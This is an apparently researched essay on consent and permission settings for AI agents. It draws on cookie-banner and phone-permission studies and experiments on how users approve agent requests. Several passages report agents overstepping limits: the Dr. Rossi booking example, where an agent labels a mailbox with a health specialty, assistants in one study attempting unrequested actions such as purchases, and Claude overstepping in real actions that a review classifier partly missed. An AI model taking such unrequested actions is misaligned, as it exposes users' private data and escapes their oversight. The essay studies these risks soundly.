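Microsoft has not classified Autopilot consistently. Its reference page for VS Code calls Autopilot "an agent mode, not a permission level" for sessions on the newer Copilot harness. A note on the same page says Autopilot is a permission level in sessions on the older Local harness, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027. In July, GitHub (2026) still described Autopilot as a permission level in its changelog.

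Autopilot changes both permissions and behavior, so neither label is quite right, and moving it to another menu didn't separate the two. With two menus, a user might expect to combine Autopilot with Manual permissions and get an agent that persists but asks before it acts. By Microsoft's description, though, Autopilot would still skip the approval prompts. The page's caution about Autopilot covers the skipped confirmations for file edits, terminal commands and outside tools, but not the questions the agent will answer itself.

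### Why behavior is harder to specify than access

Ordinary software can enforce a permission. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* explains that a user can allow all `git` commands except `git push` by setting two options when starting Copilot CLI. The ban on pushing applies even if the user has also allowed everything. Anyone can test the rule by asking Copilot to push and checking whether the command runs.

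Enforcement has gaps. Microsoft describes VS Code's automatic approval of terminal commands as a convenience rather than a security boundary, because someone can disguise a command so the rules don't recognize it. A sandbox gives firmer protection by restricting which files and network addresses a command can reach. If the user has enabled one, it still restricts terminal commands under Autopilot, but it doesn't cover every tool.

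A behavior setting usually works by adding instructions to the model's input, which make some responses more likely without ruling out others. Anthropic says that "nothing enforces" output styles. The Proactive style tells the agent to check with the user before it deletes data or changes a shared system, but that safeguard is also only an instruction. For anything that has to happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is code that the harness runs at a fixed point.

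Software can enforce some behavior, but mainly by preventing the model from doing something. Copilot CLI and Claude Code both give the model a tool for asking the user questions. Copilot CLI's `--no-ask-user` option disables that tool, according to GitHub's *Command-line commands*. In Claude Code's dontAsk mode, Anthropic says, the harness blocks the question tool even if the user has written a rule that allows it.

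No comparable switch can make an agent ask at the right moment, because the agent must first recognize that an instruction is ambiguous. If it finds one configuration file and never looks for a second, it won't see that the instruction could refer to either one, so it has no reason to ask.

Persistence is similar. A user can limit how many times Copilot continues by itself (there is no limit by default), but the agent must still judge when the job is done. Techzine reports that Microsoft considers this one of the hardest judgments for an autonomous agent, since stopping early leaves the work incomplete and stopping late wastes time and money. VS Code's experimental Advanced Autopilot still relies on a model for this judgment, but may improve it by having a second, smaller model check after each turn whether the original request is complete.

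### What can "informed" mean for a tendency?

A notice about access can be exact, for example "The agent may run every git command except push." The equivalent for behavior might be "The agent will ask fewer questions." That is accurate and much better than leaving it out, but the user still doesn't know how many fewer or what might go wrong.

An example would help users understand the consequences: "If two files match your description, the agent may choose one without asking." Most people could decide from that sentence whether they mind.

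To show the size of the change, the provider would have to measure it. It could give the agent 100 deliberately ambiguous tasks in each mode and publish how often it asked for clarification and how often it guessed wrong. If it asked in 80 tasks in the normal mode and 15 with questions discouraged, users would know that the setting makes a large difference, but not what the agent will do on a particular task. Patients similarly agree to operations knowing how often a complication occurs but not whether they will have it.

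Such figures would have limits because the provider would choose the tasks, an agent that asks about everything could score well while being too tedious to use, and the figures would apply only to the model tested.

Users can't know what an agent will do under a behavior setting, so their consent to it can reasonably be called informed if they know the direction of the change, have seen a typical consequence and can look up a measured rate.

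### When booking an appointment becomes something else

Even a clear request can lead to things that its author didn't expect. In an opinion piece for the IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy, Keivan Navaie imagines a user who asks an agent to schedule a follow-up with a Dr. Rossi. Navaie is a professor at Lancaster University and a former technology adviser to the ICO. In his example, the agent takes the following steps:

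| What the agent does | Does it serve the booking? |
|---|---|
| Reads recent messages and checks the calendar and travel times | Yes |
| Sends the doctor's last message to an outside service that extracts the proposed dates | Yes, but another company receives the message |
| Has an Italian phrase translated by a service outside the European Economic Area | Yes, but the data goes abroad |
| Stores numerical representations of the message and the invitation, so that it can recognize similar tasks | No, this helps with later tasks |
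| Notices diabetes in an attached discharge note and adds the label "endocrinology" to the mailbox | No, this helps to sort future mail |
| Finds a clash with a union organizing meeting and has a plug-in negotiate a new time with the people attending | Yes, but it may reveal the user's union ties |

Under this test, the label clearly needs a separate choice, because the agent can book the appointment without it and many people who want an appointment wouldn't want their mailbox labeled with a medical specialty. The label also creates new health data, for which the GDPR may require explicit consent. Better still, the agent shouldn't create the label unless the user asks for it.

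The translation is less clear. If the agent can't understand the message without it, refusing the translation means refusing the booking. But the agent might use a translator inside Europe, or show the phrase to the user. It would therefore be more useful to let the user choose who receives the message than to ask only whether to allow translation. Consent may not be involved if the translator acts only on the provider's instructions, under a contract that protects the data. The provider would still need a lawful way to send the data abroad.

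Navaie proposes what he calls purpose locks and goal-change gates. The system would record the agent's goal, detect when the agent proposes to expand it, and check whether the law allows the new use. It would then block the step, ask for fresh consent, or send the decision to a person.

A gate that asks for permission when the agent's goal changes would ask users at a point when they can understand the question. "May I label your mailbox by medical specialty?" is easier to answer than a general request made months earlier. But the gate has to detect the change. Software can reliably detect some signs of it, such as a new recipient or an attempt to write to long-term memory. Deciding whether a label still belongs to "schedule a follow-up" takes judgment, so the gate would be as uncertain as any other agent behavior.

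A gate can also act too late. Kochar and colleagues point out that blocking a write to a user's profile stops the agent from storing an inference but not from making it. Software could stop the agent from adding the "endocrinology" label, but a general-purpose model might already have connected the note with a specialty while reading it. Keeping the attachment from the model would be safer, and the agent probably doesn't need it to book a follow-up.

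Finally, a gate that asks for fresh consent only works if someone is there to answer. If the user has turned on a mode for unattended work, the gate can only block the step or let it through. Blocking the label does no harm, but the appointment might not get booked if the gate blocks the translation.

### What splitting costs

An agent mode can change seven things. If each had its own on-off switch, there would be 2⁷, or 128, possible combinations, and an eighth switch would double that to 256.

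The user would make only seven decisions, so the figure of 128 combinations overstates the burden on them. It matters more to the provider, which has to make sure that every combination works and that none has a surprising effect. Settings are often more complicated than an on/off switch. If each of the seven had three levels, like VS Code's permission menu, there would be 2,187 combinations.

Designers can remove combinations that make no sense. For example, if a product doesn't let an agent both work unattended and wait for approvals, that rules out one of the four states of those two switches, leaving 96 of the 128 combinations.

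Settings can also be ordered so that each stricter limit includes the weaker ones. Kochar and colleagues distinguish three limits on an agent after it finishes a task: it must not stay on the device, it must not start new activity unasked, and it must not extend itself to new apps or devices. An agent that has to leave the device can't do the other two things either, and one that must not start anything unasked can't extend itself on its own. The three limits therefore give only four distinct settings, including one with no limits, while three independent switches would give eight.

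A provider could also group the settings that the test doesn't require it to split. One menu with three levels could cover the data an agent can access, the actions it takes unasked and who reviews them. Questions, persistence, memory and training would each keep a separate switch. Users would then have five decisions to make, with 48 possible combinations, but they could no longer choose broad access with close review.

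Kochar and colleagues warn that more controls could repeat the web's flood of cookie banners. This arithmetic doesn't show whether people choose better with more options, which is an empirical question.

### What AI products already separate

Kochar and colleagues also audited the controls that companies now offer. In October 2026 they looked at 22 large technology and AI companies, found that 18 had a publicly available AI assistant or agent platform, and examined the documentation for 30 products. An AI model retrieved the pages and sorted the controls into types, and the researchers reviewed the results. They found 788 settings and actions that let a user, administrator or developer limit what a product does.

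| What people can control | Products that document it |
|---|---|
| Which apps, sites, files or networks an agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Approval before an agent acts | 19 of 28 |
| Memory | 18 of 28 |
| Use of data for training | 18 of 29 |
| Sale or sharing of data for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Use of data for analytics or product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Review of data by the provider's staff or contractors | 6 of 30 |

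The totals vary because some controls don't apply to every product. Most of the products already let people give an agent access without also agreeing to training, so a provider can hardly argue that separating the two is impractical. Controls over analytics and human review are much rarer, even though an agent can usually complete a task without either.

The audit's counts include developer platforms as well as consumer apps. The researchers checked what companies document, not whether the controls work. They viewed the pages from the United States and may have missed controls offered only in Europe. A missing opt-out also doesn't prove that a company uses the data in that way.

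Even where a control exists, users often can't tell what its default is. Companies document the default for only 40 percent of the settings and actions, and for 19 percent of the opt-outs that people have to request from the company.

The audit sorts controls into 31 named types and a category for everything else. Approval before an action is a named type, but how often an agent asks clarifying questions is not, partly because the audit is about privacy. Its categories therefore don't show whether the 19 products with approval controls let users turn off approvals and keep the clarifying questions.

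## Do people choose better when consent is divided more finely?

Extra switches only help if people use them. Studies of agents' prompts have only begun to appear, but researchers have tested finely divided choices on cookie notices and phone permissions for more than a decade. "Choosing better" can mean three different things in these studies:

- **Acceptance:** how many people say yes
- **Understanding:** whether they know what they said yes to
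- **Match:** whether the result is what they want

Suppose a website splits one cookie request into five, and the share of visitors who accept tracking falls from 60 percent to 10 percent. The drop could come from people who never wanted tracking and now have a way to refuse it, or from people who don't mind tracking but can't be bothered to tick five boxes. The acceptance rate alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

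### What moves the acceptance rate

The largest of these experiments took place on a German e-commerce site between November 2018 and March 2019. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, showed different cookie notices to 82,890 visitors. About 36,000 of them took part in the test of choices, which compared nine notices. Some had Accept and Decline buttons. Others had a box for each of five categories of cookies (one of which visitors couldn't refuse) or for each of six outside services. The boxes were either empty or already ticked.

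About 30 percent of phone users and 10 percent of desktop users accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked. When the boxes were empty, fewer than 0.1 percent accepted everything, and 1 to 4 percent allowed at least one item. On the notices with two buttons, more visitors accepted than declined. The site assigned the notices in rotation, so the groups should have had much the same preferences. Most people probably submitted the boxes as they found them to make the notice go away, so the low acceptance rates with empty boxes are weak evidence that few people want tracking. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 respondents who had clicked on a notice said it annoyed them, although fewer than 0.4 percent of the visitors invited to the survey completed it.

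The experiment shows how much a default matters, but it can't isolate the effect of granularity. As Machuletz and Böhme (2020) point out in *A User Study of Consent Dialogs after GDPR*, the notices varied both the number and the type of options at the same time.

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, came closer to isolating it. They had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they visited. Each person answered 32 pop-ups, with eight designs in all. Removing the "Reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Adding finer choices to the first page lowered it:

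| What the first page added to the accept and reject buttons | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|
| A list of purposes | −9 points |
| A list of companies | −20 points |
| Both lists | −12 points |

Two lists had less effect than one, which wouldn't be expected if more detail simply made people choose more carefully. With so few participants, the difference may be partly noise. The company names could also have put people off, because some of them, copied from real sites, looked like gibberish. Someone who refuses because a name looks suspicious doesn't necessarily understand the data use any better.

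The best recent experiment, *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), studied real choices on real websites. It showed 563 US internet users one of six cookie banners at random on each site, first on 20 assigned sites and then during a week of normal browsing. Where possible, the researchers' software passed each choice on to the site. When the banner showed every option without favoring any, people accepted all cookies 61 percent of the time during normal browsing.

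Hiding "Reject all" behind a settings button reduced the rejection rate, which had been 14 percent, by 9 percentage points. Hiding "Accept all" reduced acceptance by 43 points, mainly because people closed the banner instead. Changing the order or color of the buttons moved acceptance by less than 4 points. An extra click deters people from choosing an option, even one that most of them would otherwise choose. A provider that puts finer settings on a second page should expect fewer people to use them.

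### Few people pick and choose

In the pop-up experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, people selected particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers (1.3 percent). In about 93 percent of interactions, they never went beyond the first page. Farronato and colleagues found that people chose selectively slightly more often, accepting only some types of cookies 3 percent of the time on the neutral banner and up to 8 percent when "Reject all" was hidden.

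*Senseful Consense* (2026), a paper about plain-language cookie banners, cites a 2023 study by Advance Metrics as finding that 33 percent of people customize their choices, a much higher figure. The gap would make sense if the 33 percent is self-reported.

The few people who choose individual options seem to know what they want. Of those who accepted only some cookies in the experiment by Farronato and colleagues, 83 percent allowed cookies for preferences and functionality, and 7 percent allowed cookies for advertising. They couldn't have expressed that with a single yes or no. So a detailed menu can be worth offering even if most people ignore it, as long as they can skip it easily.

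People may also want finer control over what some recipients get than others. *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (2026) compares consent in one step with consent in several. Participants didn't find the longer version more burdensome, but they wanted both more control and less effort. They trusted healthcare providers and researchers and were willing to share freely with them, but wanted finer control over what went to insurers and policymakers. This suggests that an email agent should ask separately about sharing data with outside companies before it asks about individual folders.

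### Understanding doesn't follow from a longer list

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions in detail but gave users only one decision, whether to install the app. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether the list informed users. They surveyed 308 Android users online, and interviewed and observed 25 in a laboratory.

In both groups, about 17 percent looked at the permissions. Another 42 percent of the laboratory group didn't know that the installation page listed any. Three people said they had stopped looking. That fits consent fatigue, since about 90 percent of apps showed such a list.

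The survey also asked each person three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 3 percent answered all three correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right choice and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers included at least one right choice. Some mistakes came from the wording. Android put the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought the permission let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls.

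*It doesn't tell me anything about how my data is used* (2023) examines how people understand the purposes given in cookie notices. According to *Do we really know how our data is used?*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the research, participants saw no difference between "Advertising" and "Personalized Advertising" and weren't comfortable sharing data for either. Separate boxes for the two purposes would have given these participants two choices but no basis for answering them differently.

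People also misunderstand what refusing does. When Utz and colleagues asked survey respondents what would happen if they clicked "Decline", 28 of the 94 who answered expected to lose access to the site, and 12 expected the site to behave as if they had accepted. In the experiment by Farronato and colleagues, 52 percent of participants thought that closing a banner with the X meant rejecting cookies, and 22 percent thought it meant accepting them. On most American websites, closing the banner means accepting cookies, so someone who closes it to reject them could get the opposite result, however many categories the banner offers.

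### Regret and the "select all" button

Machuletz and Böhme measured all three outcomes in one experiment. In January 2019 they asked computer science students in Austria and Germany to find a flight on a mock website, without telling them that the study was about cookies. The 150 students in the analysis each saw one of three consent screens:

- three purposes with empty boxes and no highlighted button
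- the same three purposes with a bright yellow button, "Select all and confirm", beside a plain "Confirm selection" button
- one purpose with both buttons

The yellow button accepted all three purposes, whatever the student had ticked, and raised the share of students who accepted all three from 23 to 54 percent. Across the two groups that saw the button, about a third of the students who clicked it had first ticked at least one box, so the button overrode some students' partial selections.

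People who saw the button were also less likely to recall their choices correctly: 74 percent did, compared with 90 percent of those who saw the same purposes without it. After the researchers told students what they had agreed to, average regret in the group with the button and three purposes rose from 2.30 to 2.69 on a five-point scale. Regret rose less in the group without the button, and that increase wasn't statistically significant. Even 2.69 is below the midpoint, so the typical student didn't regret their choices much.

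The number of purposes had less effect than the button. Students who saw three purposes took a median of 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for one, but they didn't find the task more difficult or remember their choices any worse. Three choices were manageable for this fairly expert group, but we can't infer much about seven from that. The researchers call for more work on where the limit lies.

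Nouwens and colleagues also asked participants whether their answers to the consent pop-ups matched their ideal preferences. Eleven people disagreed at least somewhat, and another eleven agreed only somewhat. Some feared that refusing would break the website, while others blamed the pop-ups' design or frequency. But each person answered this question only once, after seeing all eight designs, so it's impossible to tell whether the finer designs produced a better match.

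### What people want when they see what an app is doing

The phone studies measured more directly whether permissions matched what people wanted, by showing them what an app had done. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people phones modified to take occasional screenshots when an app used a sensitive permission. After a week, the researchers showed each person the screenshots, explained what the app had accessed, and asked whether they would have prevented it.

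Participants would have blocked 35 percent of the 423 requests they saw, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. The most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data. For example, one person couldn't see why an alarm clock needed their location.

Asking users every time was unworkable because apps used these sensitive permissions 213 times an hour per person on average. But if an app asks only once, a user may let it see their location while they are looking at a map, then be surprised that it keeps checking with the screen off. In this study, about three quarters of all permission requests came when the user had no visible sign that the app was running.

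A larger study compared the two usual times to ask for permission, at installation and at first use. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera and colleagues followed 131 people for about a month each. Their phones occasionally told them that an app had just accessed some data and asked whether they would have allowed it. They said no 60 percent of the time. The researchers calculated that asking at the first use of each permission would have matched people's answers 84 percent of the time, and asking for everything at installation 25 percent.

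This is the best evidence that separate questions can bring decisions closer to what people want. But unlike installation prompts, first-use prompts split up the permissions and appear while the person is using the phone, and the study can't separate the effects of these two differences. The 60 percent may also be too high, because refusing was hypothetical. The app had already received the data and kept working, so the person lost nothing by saying no.

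The studies therefore measured quite different things:

| Study | Acceptance | Understanding | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utz and colleagues | Yes | Small survey only | No |
| Nouwens and colleagues | Yes | No | One verdict on all designs together |
| Machuletz and Böhme | Yes | Recall of what they accepted | Regret |
| Farronato and colleagues | Yes | Beliefs about closing the banner | Estimated with a model |
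| Felt and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Wijesekera and colleagues, 2015 | No | Whether they expected the access | Whether they would have blocked it |
| Wijesekera and colleagues, 2017 | No | No | Whether they would have allowed it |

### Is consent the problem, or the screens?

Some legal scholars think results like these show a problem with consent itself. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that the law leaves people to manage their own privacy, which they can't do. They deal with too many companies to manage each one separately, and they can't foresee what a company will learn by combining data that looks harmless alone. Better notices don't solve either problem.

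Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019) that consent works best when requests are rare, when people can easily picture the possible harm, and when they have reason to take each decision seriously. Cookie notices meet all three conditions poorly. A request to let an agent delete a folder might meet them fairly well, as long as the user doesn't see such requests often.

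These scholars conclude that the law should rely less on consent and put more duties on companies, regardless of what people click, as the Irish regulator did when it ruled out training on private messages.

The reply is that companies have rarely asked for consent fairly. Nouwens and colleagues checked 680 popular British websites in 2019 and found that only 11.8 percent met three basic conditions: an active yes, no pre-ticked boxes, and refusal as easy as acceptance. The systematic review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a study in which 297 of 300 news sites used dark patterns. If nearly every screen steers people towards yes, their poor choices are weak evidence that they can't choose well. The EU's Digital Services Act now restricts such designs.

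The experiments support part of this reply. Hidden buttons and pre-ticked boxes change what people choose, and Machuletz and Böhme show that a manipulative button can do harm, while offering three choices without manipulation doesn't. Banning these designs would address a real problem.

People rarely choose option by option, even when the banner isn't manipulative. They did so only 3 percent of the time on the neutral banner in the experiment by Farronato and colleagues. A fair layout also doesn't reduce the amount there is to read. The British sites that listed their outside companies named a median of 315, and where a site described them, the descriptions would have taken about 32 minutes to read on average.

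Early Android is harder to interpret. Google showed users the list of permissions, and most ignored it, which fits the critics' view. But users couldn't refuse any one permission without giving up the app, so they had little reason to study the list.

The experiments can't settle whether someone who quickly clicks "Accept all" on a fair banner has given meaningful consent, because that depends on what consent is supposed to achieve. A week of browsing also can't test Solove's point about data that companies combine years later.

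None of these studies settles the narrower question of whether finer choices on a fair screen give people more of what they want. Machuletz and Böhme came closest, but when they compared different numbers of purposes, both groups saw the yellow button. A better experiment would randomly assign people one, three or seven choices and make accepting and refusing equally easy. A week later, researchers would explain what each choice had allowed and ask participants whether they wanted to change it. If people with seven choices changed fewer of their settings, that would suggest the finer choices had helped them get what they wanted.

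### Asking less often

Several researchers suggest reducing the number of decisions instead of dividing each one further. Farronato and colleagues found that people spent an average of 7.3 seconds on a neutral banner during normal browsing. They estimated that if every site showed one, a person visiting 53 websites a week would lose time worth about $4 a week at the average American wage.

Farronato and colleagues then used a model to estimate how much better off people would be under different rules. Fair banners were worth 60 cents a week more than current American practice. A single choice in the browser was worth another $3.70 on top of the best banner, mostly because it saved time. The browser's advantage looks smaller in the May 2026 version, where they say that browser-level controls improve welfare by 150 percent more than banning manipulative designs. The European Commission proposed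 this kind of system in the Digital Omnibus, but the Council rejected it.

The 2025 model also shows that giving people what they want can conflict with the law. Its best banner treats closing the window as acceptance, since most people accept cookies anyway. Under the GDPR that isn't consent, because closing a window doesn't clearly mean yes. The model leaves out how one person's data sharing affects others, which would be a serious omission for an agent that reads other people's emails.

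Software could also predict people's decisions and prompt them only when the prediction is uncertain. Wijesekera and colleagues built a classifier that did this in 2017, using people's past decisions and the circumstances of each request, and it predicted their answers correctly at least 95 percent of the time. This would let a phone take account of the circumstances of each request without prompting the user hundreds of times an hour. But the user would see only the uncertain cases, and might never find out that a high-confidence prediction was wrong.

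## How do people respond when agents ask for permission?

Users of Claude Code accept 93 percent of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97 percent. Neither post explains how the company counted.

Figures like these could mean that people approve requests without looking, as consent fatigue would predict, or that most requests are sound. An agent fixing a bug mostly asks to run tests and install packages, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those requests too.

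If dangerous requests are rare, the approval rate can't show whether people review requests carefully. Suppose one request in a hundred is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of requests, and someone who never looks would approve 100 percent. The share of dangerous requests that people refuse is a more useful measure, but researchers can only calculate it if they know which requests are dangerous.

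### Planting a dangerous request

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that the prompts wore people out.

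The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than someone on a real project. Anthropic also used the result to argue for auto mode, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

People do better when reviewing is their only job. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 unpaid volunteers judge 12 requests each, six harmless and six that broke a restriction the user had set. In the paper's main example, the user wants an auditor to receive "summary totals only", and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks fine, but several steps earlier the agent filled that file with raw invoice data. With a conventional prompt, volunteers approved 91.7 percent of the harmless requests and 55 percent of the forbidden ones.

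If one request in a hundred were forbidden, people who behaved like these volunteers would approve about 91 percent of all requests. That is close to Anthropic's 93 percent, but they would also approve more than half of the forbidden requests.

### Are most requests sound?

People's approvals are probably sound, at least for coding agents. OpenAI tested the model that reviews actions for its coding agent, Codex, on requests that its own staff had approved in March 2026, and the model approved 99.1 percent of them. This is only weak evidence that the staff were right, because an overly lenient reviewer would also have approved most of the requests.

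People also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan (2026) reports in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that reviewers of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, with an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. In the real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users pushed back after roughly 46 percent of their prompts, usually to correct the agent after it had finished. Users can compare a plan or a finished change with what they wanted, but a single command is often harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

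Both readings of the 93 percent are therefore probably right. Most requests are harmless, and many people would miss a dangerous one.

### What developers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Forty-eight percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, described letting the agent generate it and not reading anything.

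About 77 percent of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and 62 percent said they would never give an agent sensitive data. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to doubt that people are as careful as they say.

Other users get rid of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have turned on the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. These choices could reflect trust as well as fatigue. Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people also click "allow" because they are tired or in a hurry.

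### Does a better prompt help?

Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of the prompt, which differed in what they told the reviewer and how they organized it. Each version had 20 volunteers:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
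| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around what approval would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People who saw more information understood more and made fewer bad approvals, but they took twice as long per decision. The extra time is manageable for 12 requests, but much less so for the dozens or hundreds a programmer may see in a day. It is unclear whether the last two versions differed in bad approvals, because the groups were small and the estimate is compatible with no effect.

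### Asking to be asked

Most of these studies involve programmers or people playing the part of a reviewer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

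One group had to allow or refuse every action. A second group saw only the actions that a reviewing model passed on, including all seven oversteps. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest oversteps, about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent for those who decided on every action and 54 percent for those helped by the model. The difference from the model-assisted group was less certain after correction for multiple comparisons. People in the group with its own rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved two thirds of the oversteps they were asked about. All three groups felt similarly in control.

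Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travelers would welcome. Others are harder to explain. In 56 cases, people in the third group were asked to approve something they had said beforehand the assistant should never do, and they approved it in 24.

This matters for granular consent because the third group had the most choices, but having four separate rules didn't protect people who used most of them to postpone the decision.

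### Which data do people let an agent use?

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. The tasks covered eight areas of life, including travel, health and finance. In five questions, people picked the tools and data the assistant would need. In another 20, they decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool. They had four options: always share, share but ask next time, don't share but ask next time, and never share.

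Five of the 20 permission questions included data that the task didn't need. The researchers had established which data each tool required, so they could identify errors of over-permissioning (sharing unnecessary data) and under-permissioning (withholding necessary data).

The study's setup encouraged caution, since participants first answered questions about their attitudes to privacy and every permission question included a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much. Still, 97 percent granted unnecessary access at least once, and nobody made the right choice every time. People were most careful with data that sounded sensitive. They withheld Social Security numbers in about 46 percent of cases, but unnecessarily shared the name of an online workspace in about 89 percent, perhaps because they weren't sure whether the tool needed it.

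Lack of understanding only partly explains why people share unnecessary data. They shared it about 78 percent of the time when they wrongly thought it was needed, and still shared it 38 percent of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary.

People became warier when the assistant asked for data it didn't need. The proportion who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2 to 25.6 percent, and the proportion who never chose "never share" fell from 32 to 21.2 percent. Part of the first change may be an artifact, because fewer questions contained mistakes and people had fewer chances to choose "always share" on them, but that can't explain the second change. Refusing to share unnecessary data is the right answer, though, so these figures aren't evidence that a mistake makes people trust the agent less on later tasks.

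People's choices depended heavily on context. They chose "always share" for 56 percent of entertainment data and 22 percent of financial data. Choices also varied within travel, where people chose it 44 percent of the time for calendar access but only 18 percent for access to a cloud drive, where the travel documents included passport scans. A single permission for all travel data would hide this difference.

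All of this was hypothetical. Nobody's real passport was at stake, and nobody missed a flight because they had withheld it.

### Can software predict the answer?

Wu and colleagues then built a model to make these decisions for people. It combines a language model, which uses a description of the user and their past choices, with a second system that looks for people who made similar choices and suggests what those people would do.

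The combined model predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. Its most confident predictions were 94.4 percent accurate, but they covered only 25.9 percent of requests. An assistant that relied on those predictions would still have to ask the user about the other three quarters.

Without any record of a user's choices, predictions of whether the user would allow a request were 66.9 percent accurate. Predicting approval every time would have been slightly more accurate, because people allowed 69 percent of the requests in the data. A history covering one to four tasks raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, to 77.7 percent. Asking users a few questions at the start could therefore make some later questions unnecessary.

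The test was also easier than real use. It included only "always" and "never" answers, leaving out cases where people wanted to be asked again, which are presumably harder. The full model wrongly allowed about 15 percent of the requests that people had refused.

A more basic problem with using such a model to grant permissions is that it can learn people's mistakes from their choices. Its accuracy measures how often it agrees with what people chose, and people in this study often chose to share data that nobody needed.

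### Auto mode and manual approval

In the experiment with planted commands, auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the commands that testers saw. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers rejected only six that it would have allowed.

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10:

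- **Severity of harm:** 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.
- **Explicitness of the request:** This scale separated harm that the user had directly asked for from harm that the agent caused on its own initiative.

The manually approved sessions were more likely than the auto mode sessions to contain a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, at every severity level Anthropic tested. At severity 7 or higher, the rates were 6.3 percent for manual approval and 2.4 percent for auto mode.

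These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show how often either mode causes harm. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, ten of which cause serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

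The accounts may also be unusual, since a company with confidential code is probably less likely to share its data. Users mostly picked their own mode, so if people choose manual approval for their riskiest work, manual approval will look worse than it is.

The planted commands are better evidence because the testers and the classifier were given the same ones, but those commands were clearly dangerous. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. Anthropic says auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

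The evidence supports only the limited claim that the classifier catches more of the obviously dangerous commands than a typical person clicking through prompts does. It provides almost no information about the other half of auto mode, which nudges the agent to ask fewer questions. If the agent guesses and edits the wrong configuration file, the user can usually undo the edit, so the mistake would score at or near 0 for severity however much time the user lost.

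### Do users know that a mode also changes behavior?

No published study appears to have tested what users expect to happen to an agent's questions, persistence or working methods when they switch modes. The experiments above measure whether people approve actions or share data.

The nearest evidence is *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026), which reconstructs 30 incidents from public bug reports about three coding agents. In 17 of them, the user relied on an existing control but couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Nobody reported noticing the problem before the agent acted, and 16 people noticed only after damage had occurred.

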